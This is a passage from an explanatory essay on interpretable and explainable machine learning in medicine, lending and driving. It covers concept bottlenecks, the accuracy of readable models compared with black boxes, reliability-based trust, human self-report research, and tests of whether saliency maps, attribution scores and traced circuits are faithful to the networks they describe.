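where $U_k$ is the activation of concept $k$ and $\tilde{W}_{ck}(U)$ is its multiplier for this image. (The full version also sums over positions in the picture.) In a photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". When the network mistook a basketball game for volleyball, the trail showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had counted toward both answers.

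The sum is exact, but the multipliers depend on the other concepts in the image, so removing one concept can change what the rest contribute. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore deleted concepts in order of contribution, and the scores fell faster than when they used other rankings. In early layers, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small set of concepts is active in every image and probably stores a sort of average. A doctor would learn almost nothing from a trail that listed one of these. In a study, 38 volunteers found the concepts much easier to interpret than the channels of a similar network, though they rated some concepts low. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, fell by less than three percentage points compared with the same design without the autoencoder.

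Extracting concepts from a finished network can introduce much larger errors. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a network had classified perfectly and replaced the network's internal values with versions rebuilt from concepts. With one earlier method, accuracy on images of trains fell to 40%. Their own method, which penalizes changes in the network's predictions, kept it at 100%.

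### When a concept's name means little

A concept score is usually a number with several decimal places, which leaves room for other information. Suppose a network reports "bone spur: 0.90" for patients from one clinic and "bone spur: 0.91" for patients from another. A radiologist would treat the two scores as equal, but $f$ could use the last digit to tell the clinics apart and grade their patients differently. Researchers call this information leakage. Training both parts together encourages this leakage, because hidden information that improves the grade reduces the first term of the formula. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) acknowledges that results depend heavily on $\lambda$, which sets how strictly the concepts must match their labels. When Koh and colleagues set it too low for the knee X-rays, replacing the model's findings with the true ones, as a radiologist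 correcting it would, made its grades slightly worse.

Labels for every concept are expensive, so many engineers now add the bottleneck to a network after training. They keep the original network fixed and learn only a conversion from its internal values to concept scores, followed by a new final step. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that random conversions, which have no meaning at all, can reach competitive accuracy. A case with two internal values, $a_1$ and $a_2$, makes the reason clear. Mix them arbitrarily and call the results "bone spur" and "narrow joint":

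$$c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad c_2 = 3a_1 - a_2$$

The final step can undo the mixing:

$$a_1 = \frac{c_1 + 2c_2}{7}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{3c_1 - c_2}{7}$$

The readable model can then make exactly the same decision as the original network. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks whose internal values lie in a flat subspace, provided there are at least as many concepts as the subspace has dimensions. A vendor who advertises a readable medical model with no loss of accuracy has therefore not yet shown that the model's "bone spur" concept represents bone spurs.

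The concepts' names can be wrong even without leakage. Some engineers train the network to recognise concepts using a separate, well-labelled collection of images, in which the same concept may look different than it does in the task's own images. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart, and relying less on the concepts the more easily it succeeds. Other engineers use a vision-language model to label the images. Its random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if it always applies "sky" and "clouds" together, the network learns to confuse them.

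Defenders can fairly reply that these are failures of particular models, and that anyone with correctly labelled cases can check for them. When Koh and colleagues checked their bottleneck model on the knee X-rays, its findings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the radiologists' labels, compared with 0.72 for findings read out of an ordinary network.

### The price in accuracy

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an additive model. The table shows its result beside the earlier ones. Higher AUC and lower error are better.

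| Task | Measure | Opaque model | More readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | AUC | 0.86 (neural network) | 0.77 (logistic regression) |
| Prediction task in the 2026 comparison | AUC | 0.917 | 0.900 (additive model) |
| Arthritis in knee X-rays | typical error, scale of 0 to 3 | 0.441 | 0.418 (concept bottleneck) |
| Bird species in photographs | share wrong | 17.5% | 19.9% (concept bottleneck) |

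Readable models do worst in the pneumonia row, but the one used there is logistic regression, which is old and rigid. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana says that additive models are often as accurate as full-complexity models. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin says that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the data, and her own team's won a prize. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* calls the superiority of black boxes a myth and says they are popular partly because they take little effort.

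The 2026 comparison complicates this. A gap of 0.017 means that, out of 1,000 pairs of cases with different outcomes, the black box ranks about 17 more correctly. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* treats this as a real loss. It also reports that a predictor built from the black box's SHAP scores reaches 0.895, and concludes that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and conveys nearly as much about the task. But explanations can convey a lot about a task without being faithful to the model, and the comparison gives no credit for interactions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also warns of "double trouble", because developers have to debug both the model and its explanation. The 2026 study provides an example, since the obvious way to read one set of explanations reversed every local model.

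Other critics doubt the premise. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that readable models can't adequately represent many real problems. *No silver bullet* points out that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. Rudin agrees that no single definition will fit every field, and accepts that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, though she had not found one. She proposes forbidding black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists or, as a milder rule, requiring their makers to publish the accuracy of readable alternatives. The milder rule seems easy to defend, since without that figure a hospital can't tell how much accuracy it gains by giving up readability.

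### Models that read and write

Nothing in the table involves free text, and no one has built a readable model that can do the work of a large language model. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that other researchers have extended both ingredients of *FaCT* to language. But the tests in *FaCT* used image classifiers with at most a few tens of millions of weights, hundreds of times fewer than a modest language model has.

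Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, thinks Rudin's choice between a readable model and a black box is no longer available in many fields, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". He would use the language model to read documents but not to make the decision. In his example, a language model reads a benefit claimant's documents and proposes values for her employment, income, residence and contributions. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, then works out whether she is eligible. If the values conflict, the network sends the language model back to the documents. Experts would approve every link beforehand, and the claimant could challenge a particular value or link.

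This is a concept bottleneck on a larger scale, in which an opaque model extracts the inputs for a readable decision. If the language model misreads a payslip, the rest of the trail will be clear and logical but wrong, though the claimant could at least spot the false income figure. Leonelli describes the design without testing it, and says that translating language into fixed variables is its least certain part. A lender might not need that step, because it already holds income and debts as numbers, but a hospital diagnosing patients from scans and ward notes would depend on it for almost all its inputs.

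## The view that proven reliability matters more than reasons

A hospital that works from scans and ward notes may have no accurate readable model. It could instead test an opaque model thoroughly and use it only where it has proved accurate, without requiring reasons for its decisions. Doctors already use many drugs because tests show that they work, without knowing how. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors should judge medical AI in the same way. Rudin reached the opposite conclusion, as the previous section described.

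### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts can explain why an arch will bear a load because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Knowledge of disease is much patchier. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, even though researchers generally had a theory of why each would help.

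Medical treatments have also hurt people even when there were convincing reasons to use them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those people were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group.

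London concludes that accuracy should usually count for more than explanation where causal knowledge is this incomplete. Suppose an opaque model finds 92 of every 100 tumours and a readable one finds 88. Over 1,000 tumours, a hospital that insists on the readable model would miss 40 more.

Under his proposal, regulators would approve a model for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions, rather than take a vendor's accuracy figure on trust. Developers would test the model on data from several populations and look for circumstances in which it fails. They would then run a trial against ordinary care, measuring outcomes that matter to patients, and keep checking the model once it was in use. Published tests of medical AI have often fallen well short of this standard.

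London also reads the asthma rule differently. He accepts the model's estimate as correct for patients given the usual care and objects only to using it to decide who could go without that care, which the data could not show. A readable model might even encourage this mistake, since people who see a clear curve can easily take a correlation for a cause. His objection is fair, but the doctors found the problem by reading a rule, whereas a trial would have revealed it only by sending asthma patients home.

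### Trusting a process without following it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the philosophical version of this view. They call it computational reliabilism: a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. The grounds for trusting it are of four kinds:

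- tests of its outputs against known solutions and experimental data
- checks that its results do not depend on some artificial feature of the model
- its history of successes and failures in use
- the judgment of experts

None of these requires anyone to follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could justify trust instead, because a heat map comes from a second program, and a doctor who can't follow the first has no obvious reason to trust the second. This objection doesn't apply to a model that a person can read directly, such as a list of three rules. Engineers can also test an explanation by changing the input it mentions, which weakens the objection.

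Durán and Jongsma do not think a reliable result is enough to determine what a doctor should do. If a model predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms so that the baby might avoid the side effects. Both doctors can accept the prediction and claim to be putting safety first.

In 2021 the medical AI researchers Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a narrower argument, that current explanations cannot justify an individual clinical decision. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess what the model responded to there, such as inflamed tissue or the edge of the heart. She is likely to assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself, so the map makes her more confident without giving her any information. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's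 pros 'not what they appear'* describes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding". In Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the Harvard researcher Rajpurkar concludes from a study of such maps that they are not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

These critics can still find a use for explanations. According to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article about a talk by Ghassemi, developers should use them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Researchers did this kind of audit when they used LIME to discover that a text classifier relied on message headers. An auditor can look for a pattern across hundreds of cases and then test it, which a doctor can't do with one patient's map.

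### How well people report their own reasons

If opaque models are unacceptable because they cannot give true reasons, it matters whether doctors and loan officers can. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects evidence that people often cannot. In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it.

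Another of their studies suggests where such reasons come from. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Both groups were apparently relying on a common but mistaken theory about what moves readers. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people's reports can be accurate, but they think this happens when the real cause is also plausible.

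Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, went further and asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and the total rose to no more than 26% when it included swaps they reported in interviews afterwards.

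Some of the explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, so they could not have been reasons for the original choice. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap scored both kinds as equally confident, detailed and emotional. A few participants gave what must have been their original reasons, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. Participants detected at most a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

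These experiments show that a fluent, sincere explanation can be false, but not how often a doctor's explanation is. Nisbett and Wilson say that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Other psychologists reanalysed a related experiment and found that participants did have some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the decision process with its psychological causes. A shopper might accurately report comparing the stockings without knowing what caused her choice. For a refused borrower, however, the cause is what matters, because a loan officer who sincerely cites the borrower's debts may have been swayed by her accent.

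### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this sort to argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Bonezzi et al. (2022) report three experiments suggesting that the public demands less transparency from human decision-makers than from machines. Young (2022) reports that the team attributes this to people wrongly believing they understand how other people decide.

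Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill rejects the second premise. There are good grounds for this, since finding that loan officers cannot explain themselves might be a reason to ask more of them. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain kinds of situation.

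It can be fair to hold machines to a different standard if they can meet it. Engineers can change a patient's lactate reading to normal, run the alarm again and see whether it still sounds. Nobody can rerun a doctor's decision with one fact changed and her memory of the first decision erased. Machines can also spread a mistake further. A loan officer's bias affects the people who come to her desk, while a model with the same bias may affect every applicant at several banks. But the ability to rerun a model also supports London's view, because it makes hidden bias easier to measure in a model than in a person, even when nobody can interpret the model.

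### What an average can hide

Good average performance does not tell a particular patient whether the decision about her was right. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of patients who are going into shock and stays silent for 90% of the others, and that 5% of patients are going into shock. Among 10,000 patients, it sounds correctly for 450 and falsely for 950. About a third of alarms are genuine:

$$\frac{450}{450 + 950} \approx 0.32$$

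A hospital can measure this figure and tell its doctors, but the figure is the same for all 1,400 patients. If one patient's lactate result was mistyped, the doctor can dismiss that patient's alarm only if she spots the error and knows that the alarm depended on lactate. She could check every input if there were only two, but with thousands she needs some indication of which ones mattered.

A reliable model can also become unreliable when circumstances change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a model that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when a scan is unclear, the model correctly leans toward a serious diagnosis because of their postcode. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still does this, and some patients have operations they do not need. The error is hard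 to notice because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues say only randomised trials would expose the overtreatment.

Routine monitoring might also miss it because so few patients are affected. If 2% of patients live in that postcode and the model's accuracy for them falls from 95% to 60%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 percentage points. A trail that listed the postcode among the grounds for a diagnosis could alert any doctor who knew that the factory had shut. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of these systems.

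Véliz and colleagues also think that aspirin is a poor comparison. Aspirin's mechanism stays constant, whereas many models change as they receive new data. How a model works also depends on the people who build it, and they may build in value judgments. A recommendation for chemotherapy could favour a longer life over less pain without the patient knowing about the trade-off. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system offer several treatments with their risks, so that doctor and patient can choose. This would help with trade-offs that developers recognise, but not with those they have built in unknowingly.

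### Reasons as commitments

Even an inaccurate account of one's own thinking can be useful if the speaker has to stand by it. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she was refused because her debts exceed 40% of her income. The applicant can dispute the figure or argue that the limit is unfair. If the officer then approves someone with debts at 45% of income, the first applicant can ask why. The reason constrains later decisions whether or not it describes what went through the officer's mind, so the stocking and photograph experiments do not undermine this use of reasons.

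Attaching a reason to a network's output does not bind the network to it, but the bank could commit to that reason instead. Verfassungsblog, discussing public agencies, favours keeping the existing human standard of explanation for decisions made with AI, so that the agency remains fully responsible and people can question it in ordinary language. This works only if the agency ensures that the model's later decisions agree with the reasons the agency gives. If the bank cites a 40% limit that its model does not apply, the applicant may pay off debts to meet it and be refused again.

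The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on this kind of interest. People live under rules made by employers, lenders and governments, and they need to be able to act on those rules and contest them. She calls this informed self-advocacy. It applies to future decisions, as when a loan applicant decides which debt to pay off first, and to past ones, as when she shows that the bank used the wrong figure or an unfair rule. A lender that is right 99% of the time still denies her this ability if it tells her nothing. Vredenburgh's argument requires an account of the rules and how they applied to the applicant, not a trace of every hidden unit. The argument is less persuasive in an emergency, because a patient going into shock has a much stronger interest in surviving than in planning around the alarm's rules.

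### What would settle the matter

For the hospital alarm, both sides could accept a trial that assigned some wards an opaque model and others a readable one, then compared deaths and unnecessary treatment. The more accurate model might not produce better results. Suppose doctors act on 80% of the correct findings from the opaque model that finds 92 of every 100 tumours, and 90% of those from the readable model that finds 88. They would treat about 74 tumours with the opaque model and 79 with the readable one. The philosopher Thomas Grote expects readable designs to be the most promising answer to opacity in medicine, partly because opacity can interfere with how clinicians and machines decide together. If patients did better with the readable model, London should accept that result, since he judges models by what happens to patients. If they did better with the opaque model, defenders of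 readable models should accept that too, at least where their case rests on safety, provided that the trial covered the patients on whom the hospital will use the model and that monitoring could detect later changes.

Cars are harder to test because fatal crashes are rare. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a company that wants 95% confidence that its car is no worse must drive $n$ miles without a death, where

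$$e^{-n/100{,}000{,}000} \le 0.05$$

This gives about 300 million miles. Strictly speaking, a major software update would restart the count. Someone who puts reliability first could accept that mileage as proof and, before reaching it, use less serious crashes as evidence. An investigator would still want to know why a particular car failed to brake.

Lending is the least favourable case for relying on performance alone. A bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have. To measure how often its refusals are wrong, it would have to approve a random sample of the applicants its model rejects and wait several years. This could show that the model was accurate, but Vredenburgh's objection would remain until refused applicants could also find out which rule had counted against them and challenge it.

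## Do input scores and traced circuits report what the network used?

A refused applicant who reads that her debts counted most has to trust that they did. Anyone can check an explanation of the two-input hospital alarm against its formula, but nobody has a list of the true reasons for a decision by a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead change the input, the training data or the network itself, and see whether the output or the explanation changes as it should. Any one of these tests can pass a bad explanation or reject a good one.

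### Tests without an answer key

The most common test is to delete inputs. Suppose an explanation names a set of inputs $R$ as the reasons for a score $s(x)$. Shanklin and colleagues define two standard measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real reasons should lower the score, while sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because keeping only those reasons should barely change the score.

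For the alarm's patient with both findings, an explanation might name only raised lactate. Removing lactate lowers the score from 4 to 1, so comprehensiveness is 3, which is good. Keeping only lactate also gives a score of 1, so sufficiency is 3, which is bad. If another hospital's alarm scores 4 whenever at least one finding is present, the same explanation gets 0 on both measures, which is good for sufficiency but bad for comprehensiveness. Lactate alone is enough to sound this alarm, but removing it makes no difference because the patient still has low blood pressure.

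Sufficiency can also change when the explanation method stays the same. El Kacemi and colleagues retrained their legal model with a penalty against stereotypes, which worsened the sufficiency of SHAP's top words. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The retrained models may have relied on more words, in which case a short list would explain them less well even if SHAP's scores were accurate.

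Deletion also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a program blanks out part of an X-ray, the score may fall because the blank looks strange, not because the missing part mattered. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, published in 2024, tested saliency maps on chest X-rays by keeping the pixels each map ranked highest and measuring how well the network's prediction held up. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, while a random choice of pixels scored 0.683, possibly because scattered pixels preserve a rough outline of the whole chest. The paper recommends caution with the measure because the measure's rankings did not match those from a related test or from visual inspection.

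In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR. Engineers delete the top-scored inputs from the training cases and train a new network on the rest, so that the gaps are familiar to it. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted inputs contained something useful. But this tests the new network, which may find the same pattern in related inputs, as with asthma and prescriptions in the pneumonia records. Its accuracy may therefore hardly fall even if the original network relied heavily on the deleted inputs.

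Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation. An explanation that barely changes cannot reflect what the network learned. But passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, since randomly drawn dots would also change from one run to the next.

Researchers come closest to knowing the right explanation when they plant a shortcut in the training data themselves, like the snow behind every wolf in the LIME experiment. They know what the network could have learned and can check whether the explanation points to it. A hospital looking for an unknown shortcut can't make this check. Adebayo and others argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations may be ineffective at finding shortcuts nobody already suspects.

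### Maps that survive random weights

The best-known results from randomising weights come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which scrambled the weights of image networks one layer at a time, starting at the output. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled. So did maps from guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM.

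These maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which needs no training and no network, produces very similar pictures. A radiologist might see the edge of a lung highlighted and conclude that the network had used it, even though the same highlight would appear for an untrained network.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. They argue that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

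Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird remained visible in its map after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies each gradient by the input image. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method does depend on the network's weights, though a doctor looking at a map that shows only the strength of each score could easily miss the change.

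Work from 2026 supports the original finding and shows that much depends on the details of the test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of a network hardly changed one newer method's maps, with similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method whose maps also look like edge drawings, but after the weights were randomized, the regions it selected in 100 photographs overlapped with the original ones by only about 4%. If a map looks like an edge drawing, that is a reason to run the test, but it is not enough to predict the result.

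The result can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map seemed to fail clearly, with a similarity of 0.963 before and after randomisation on a common measure. That score was high because smooth maps with no negative values tend to resemble one another. The top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. Failing one properly is good grounds for rejecting a method, but passing is only weak evidence that a particular map is correct.

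### What radiologists' markings can test

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared heat maps from seven methods with the places where specialists saw disease, across ten common conditions. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods located the conditions less well than radiologists did. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on conditions that were small or had complicated shapes, and its maps tended to be better when the model was more confident. The gap for small conditions is unsurprising because Grad-CAM's grid may have only 14 cells on each side, but a small nodule can matter a great deal to the patient.

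An earlier study gave a more favourable result. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency maps against eye-tracking data from five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did.

Neither study directly tests faithfulness. Suppose a network diagnoses a collapsed lung by spotting the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the tube and score worse against the radiologists' markings than an unfaithful map that highlighted the lung. Oh and Jin note that outside annotations can confirm an explanation only if we assume the model already tracks the phenomenon. Hospitals often want the explanation in order to find out whether that assumption is true.

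During the pandemic, many research groups published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In many of the training sets, however, the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources, so any peculiarity of one source's equipment or labelling could predict the diagnosis. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, made small variations on it, and audited hundreds of models on thousands of images, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models performed worse on new datasets, which indicated that they were relying on shortcuts, and the researchers then set out to identify those shortcuts.

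In this investigation, the drop in accuracy on new data showed that something was wrong before anyone had explained a single decision. Explanations then provided useful leads, because lower accuracy does not show whether the network relied on an arrow, a text label or the position of the patient. An engineer can check a lead by moving or removing the suspected mark and running the network again.

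### Innocent scores from a guilty model

A lender might try to mislead auditors, though the developers of the COVID networks presumably did not. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered cases, many of them unrealistic. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can exploit this by adding a component that recognises such cases and sends them to a harmless model, while real applications go to a discriminatory one. LIME and SHAP then describe mostly the harmless model. An auditor would do better to take real applications, change only the suspected input, and compare the decisions, provided the altered applications still look real.

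An owner may not need to falsify an explanation to get one that looks good, because legitimate methods can disagree. *qZACH-ViT* applied several methods to one prediction for a retinal scan. Occlusion methods, which cover parts of the image in turn, and gradient methods emphasised a narrow region near the bottom. Grad-CAM and the network's built-in map spread the importance over a wider area. A company that computes all of these can show a patient or regulator whichever looks best. To prevent this, someone has to choose the method before seeing its result and store that choice with the decision.

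### The impossibility theorem

Better software cannot remove every difficulty. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some popular scores cannot reliably show whether raising or lowering an input would help a refused applicant, which is what she is most likely to ask.

The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline $\mu$:

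$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score its function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Two hypothetical lenders score applicants only on how much of their credit limit they use. One applicant uses 30% of hers, and the baseline is someone who uses none. The first lender adds two-thirds of a point for every 10% of the limit used. The second adds 1.5 points per 10% up to 20%, then subtracts 1 point for every further 10%. Both lenders give her 2 points and the baseline 0, so a complete method has to assign her credit use a score of 2 both times. Yet she would gain points by using more of her limit at the first lender and less at the second.

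Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen at any input. For any attribution and any behaviour of the model near the applicant, they can construct a model that has both. Their two main assumptions are that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the applicant is asking about, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to bend outside that neighbourhood. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size easily meet the second condition.

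To state the result precisely, suppose someone uses an attribution to choose between two claims, such as "more credit use raises the score" and "more credit use lowers it". Call the chance of correctly accepting the first claim specificity and the chance of correctly accepting the second sensitivity, each calculated for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

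Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

A guarantee has to cover the worst possible network, and real networks might be less awkward. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables of data, including credit approvals, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and examined 20 cases per network. To find the right answers, they moved one input up and down by a tenth of its range and recorded the model's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result may matter less, because each input was a single pixel and people seldom need to know what one pixel did.

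The theorem also implies that a score of zero does not, in general, mean that an input had no effect, though it is commonly read that way. The input's effects can cancel out between the baseline and the case in question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival.

A SHAP value can still be an exact account of how the applicant's score differs from the comparison group's. She makes a mistake only when she uses it to predict what changing an input would do. Even that prediction works for models that simply weigh and add their inputs. For any smooth model, the plain gradient also predicts the effect of a small enough change.

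For larger changes, the reliable approach is to make the change and run the model. Suppose we want to know whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$ when an input moves by up to $\delta$, and the model's slope never exceeds $L$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ runs at random points will detect such a movement with probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

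and will never report one that doesn't exist. If $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a probability of about 92%. For ten inputs that vary together, the number of runs rises to roughly 20,000, and it keeps growing exponentially with the number of inputs. A lender can afford that for a handful of inputs, but nobody could do it for every pixel of a car's camera image.

Counterfactual explanations already rest on such runs, so the theorem is another reason to store them alongside the scores.

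### Checking a circuit against the network

A traced circuit is a stronger claim than a list of scores because it describes intermediate steps. The replacement model's error terms guarantee that its output matches the original model's, even if the traced steps are wrong.

The alarm shows how this can happen. Suppose an engineer replaces its hidden units with the additive formula $2x_1 + 2x_2$. For the patient with both findings, the formula and the network both give 4, so no correction is needed. But the formula has no step that detects the combination of findings, so the trace would misdescribe how the network reached 4 despite having no error. For a patient with raised lactate alone, the formula gives 2 and the network gives 1, so the software would add a correction of −1 to match the network.

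A more demanding test is to remove the error terms that correct the replacement model and check whether its output still matches the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues reported that it did in about half of cases when transcoder features fully replaced the MLP layers. In the other half, what the features missed was large enough to change the answer. A hospital that stored a circuit in a reasoning trail would therefore need to store the error terms too, and state how much of the result passed through them.

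Some graphs also stop well before the decision. The image generator that Mazur and colleagues traced has 57 blocks of layers, but their graphs cover only the first 16. The graphs don't show how the other 41 blocks turn the traced features into a picture. A similar graph for a self-driving car might explain how the network came to represent a pedestrian but not what it did with that information before braking.

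It is also hard to know how often tracing succeeds. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, but they developed the method they were judging. Mazur and colleagues describe their search as exploratory. They looked at roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. This is a sensible precaution against reporting only successes, but their case studies still come from graphs that made enough sense to suggest a hypothesis, and an investigator cannot choose which crash to explain.

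Interventions in the original network provide the best evidence that traced links are real. In five of Mazur and colleagues' ten blind comparisons, three annotators judged the images, and their agreement was 0.71 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing features from the graph destroyed the object in the picture less often than changing features chosen merely because they were active at the same time. This suggests that the connections contain information missing from a list of active features. The result is weaker evidence for any single link, because what the researchers called a feature was often a group of two to six, and the annotators judged only the finished image.

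### Two circuits for one alarm

Sometimes several circuits fit the same network. The alarm's score is $h_1 + 2h_2$, and it sounds at 2. Suppose an engineer switches off one hidden unit and keeps the other:

| Patient | Full network | $h_1$ only | $h_2$ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0, silent | 0, silent | 0, silent |
| One finding | 1, silent | 1, silent | 0, silent |
| Both findings | 4, sounds | 2, sounds | 2, sounds |

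Either unit alone makes the right decision for every patient, so each passes as a circuit when the test checks only decisions, although both fail when it requires the exact score. Someone who tested only the first unit would conclude that the network counts findings and compares the count with a threshold, while someone who tested only the second would conclude that it detects the combination.

Larger networks have the same problem. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions like "both findings". They found that many different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. A hospital that publishes one circuit should therefore say whether it looked for others, though in a network with billions of weights it could search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

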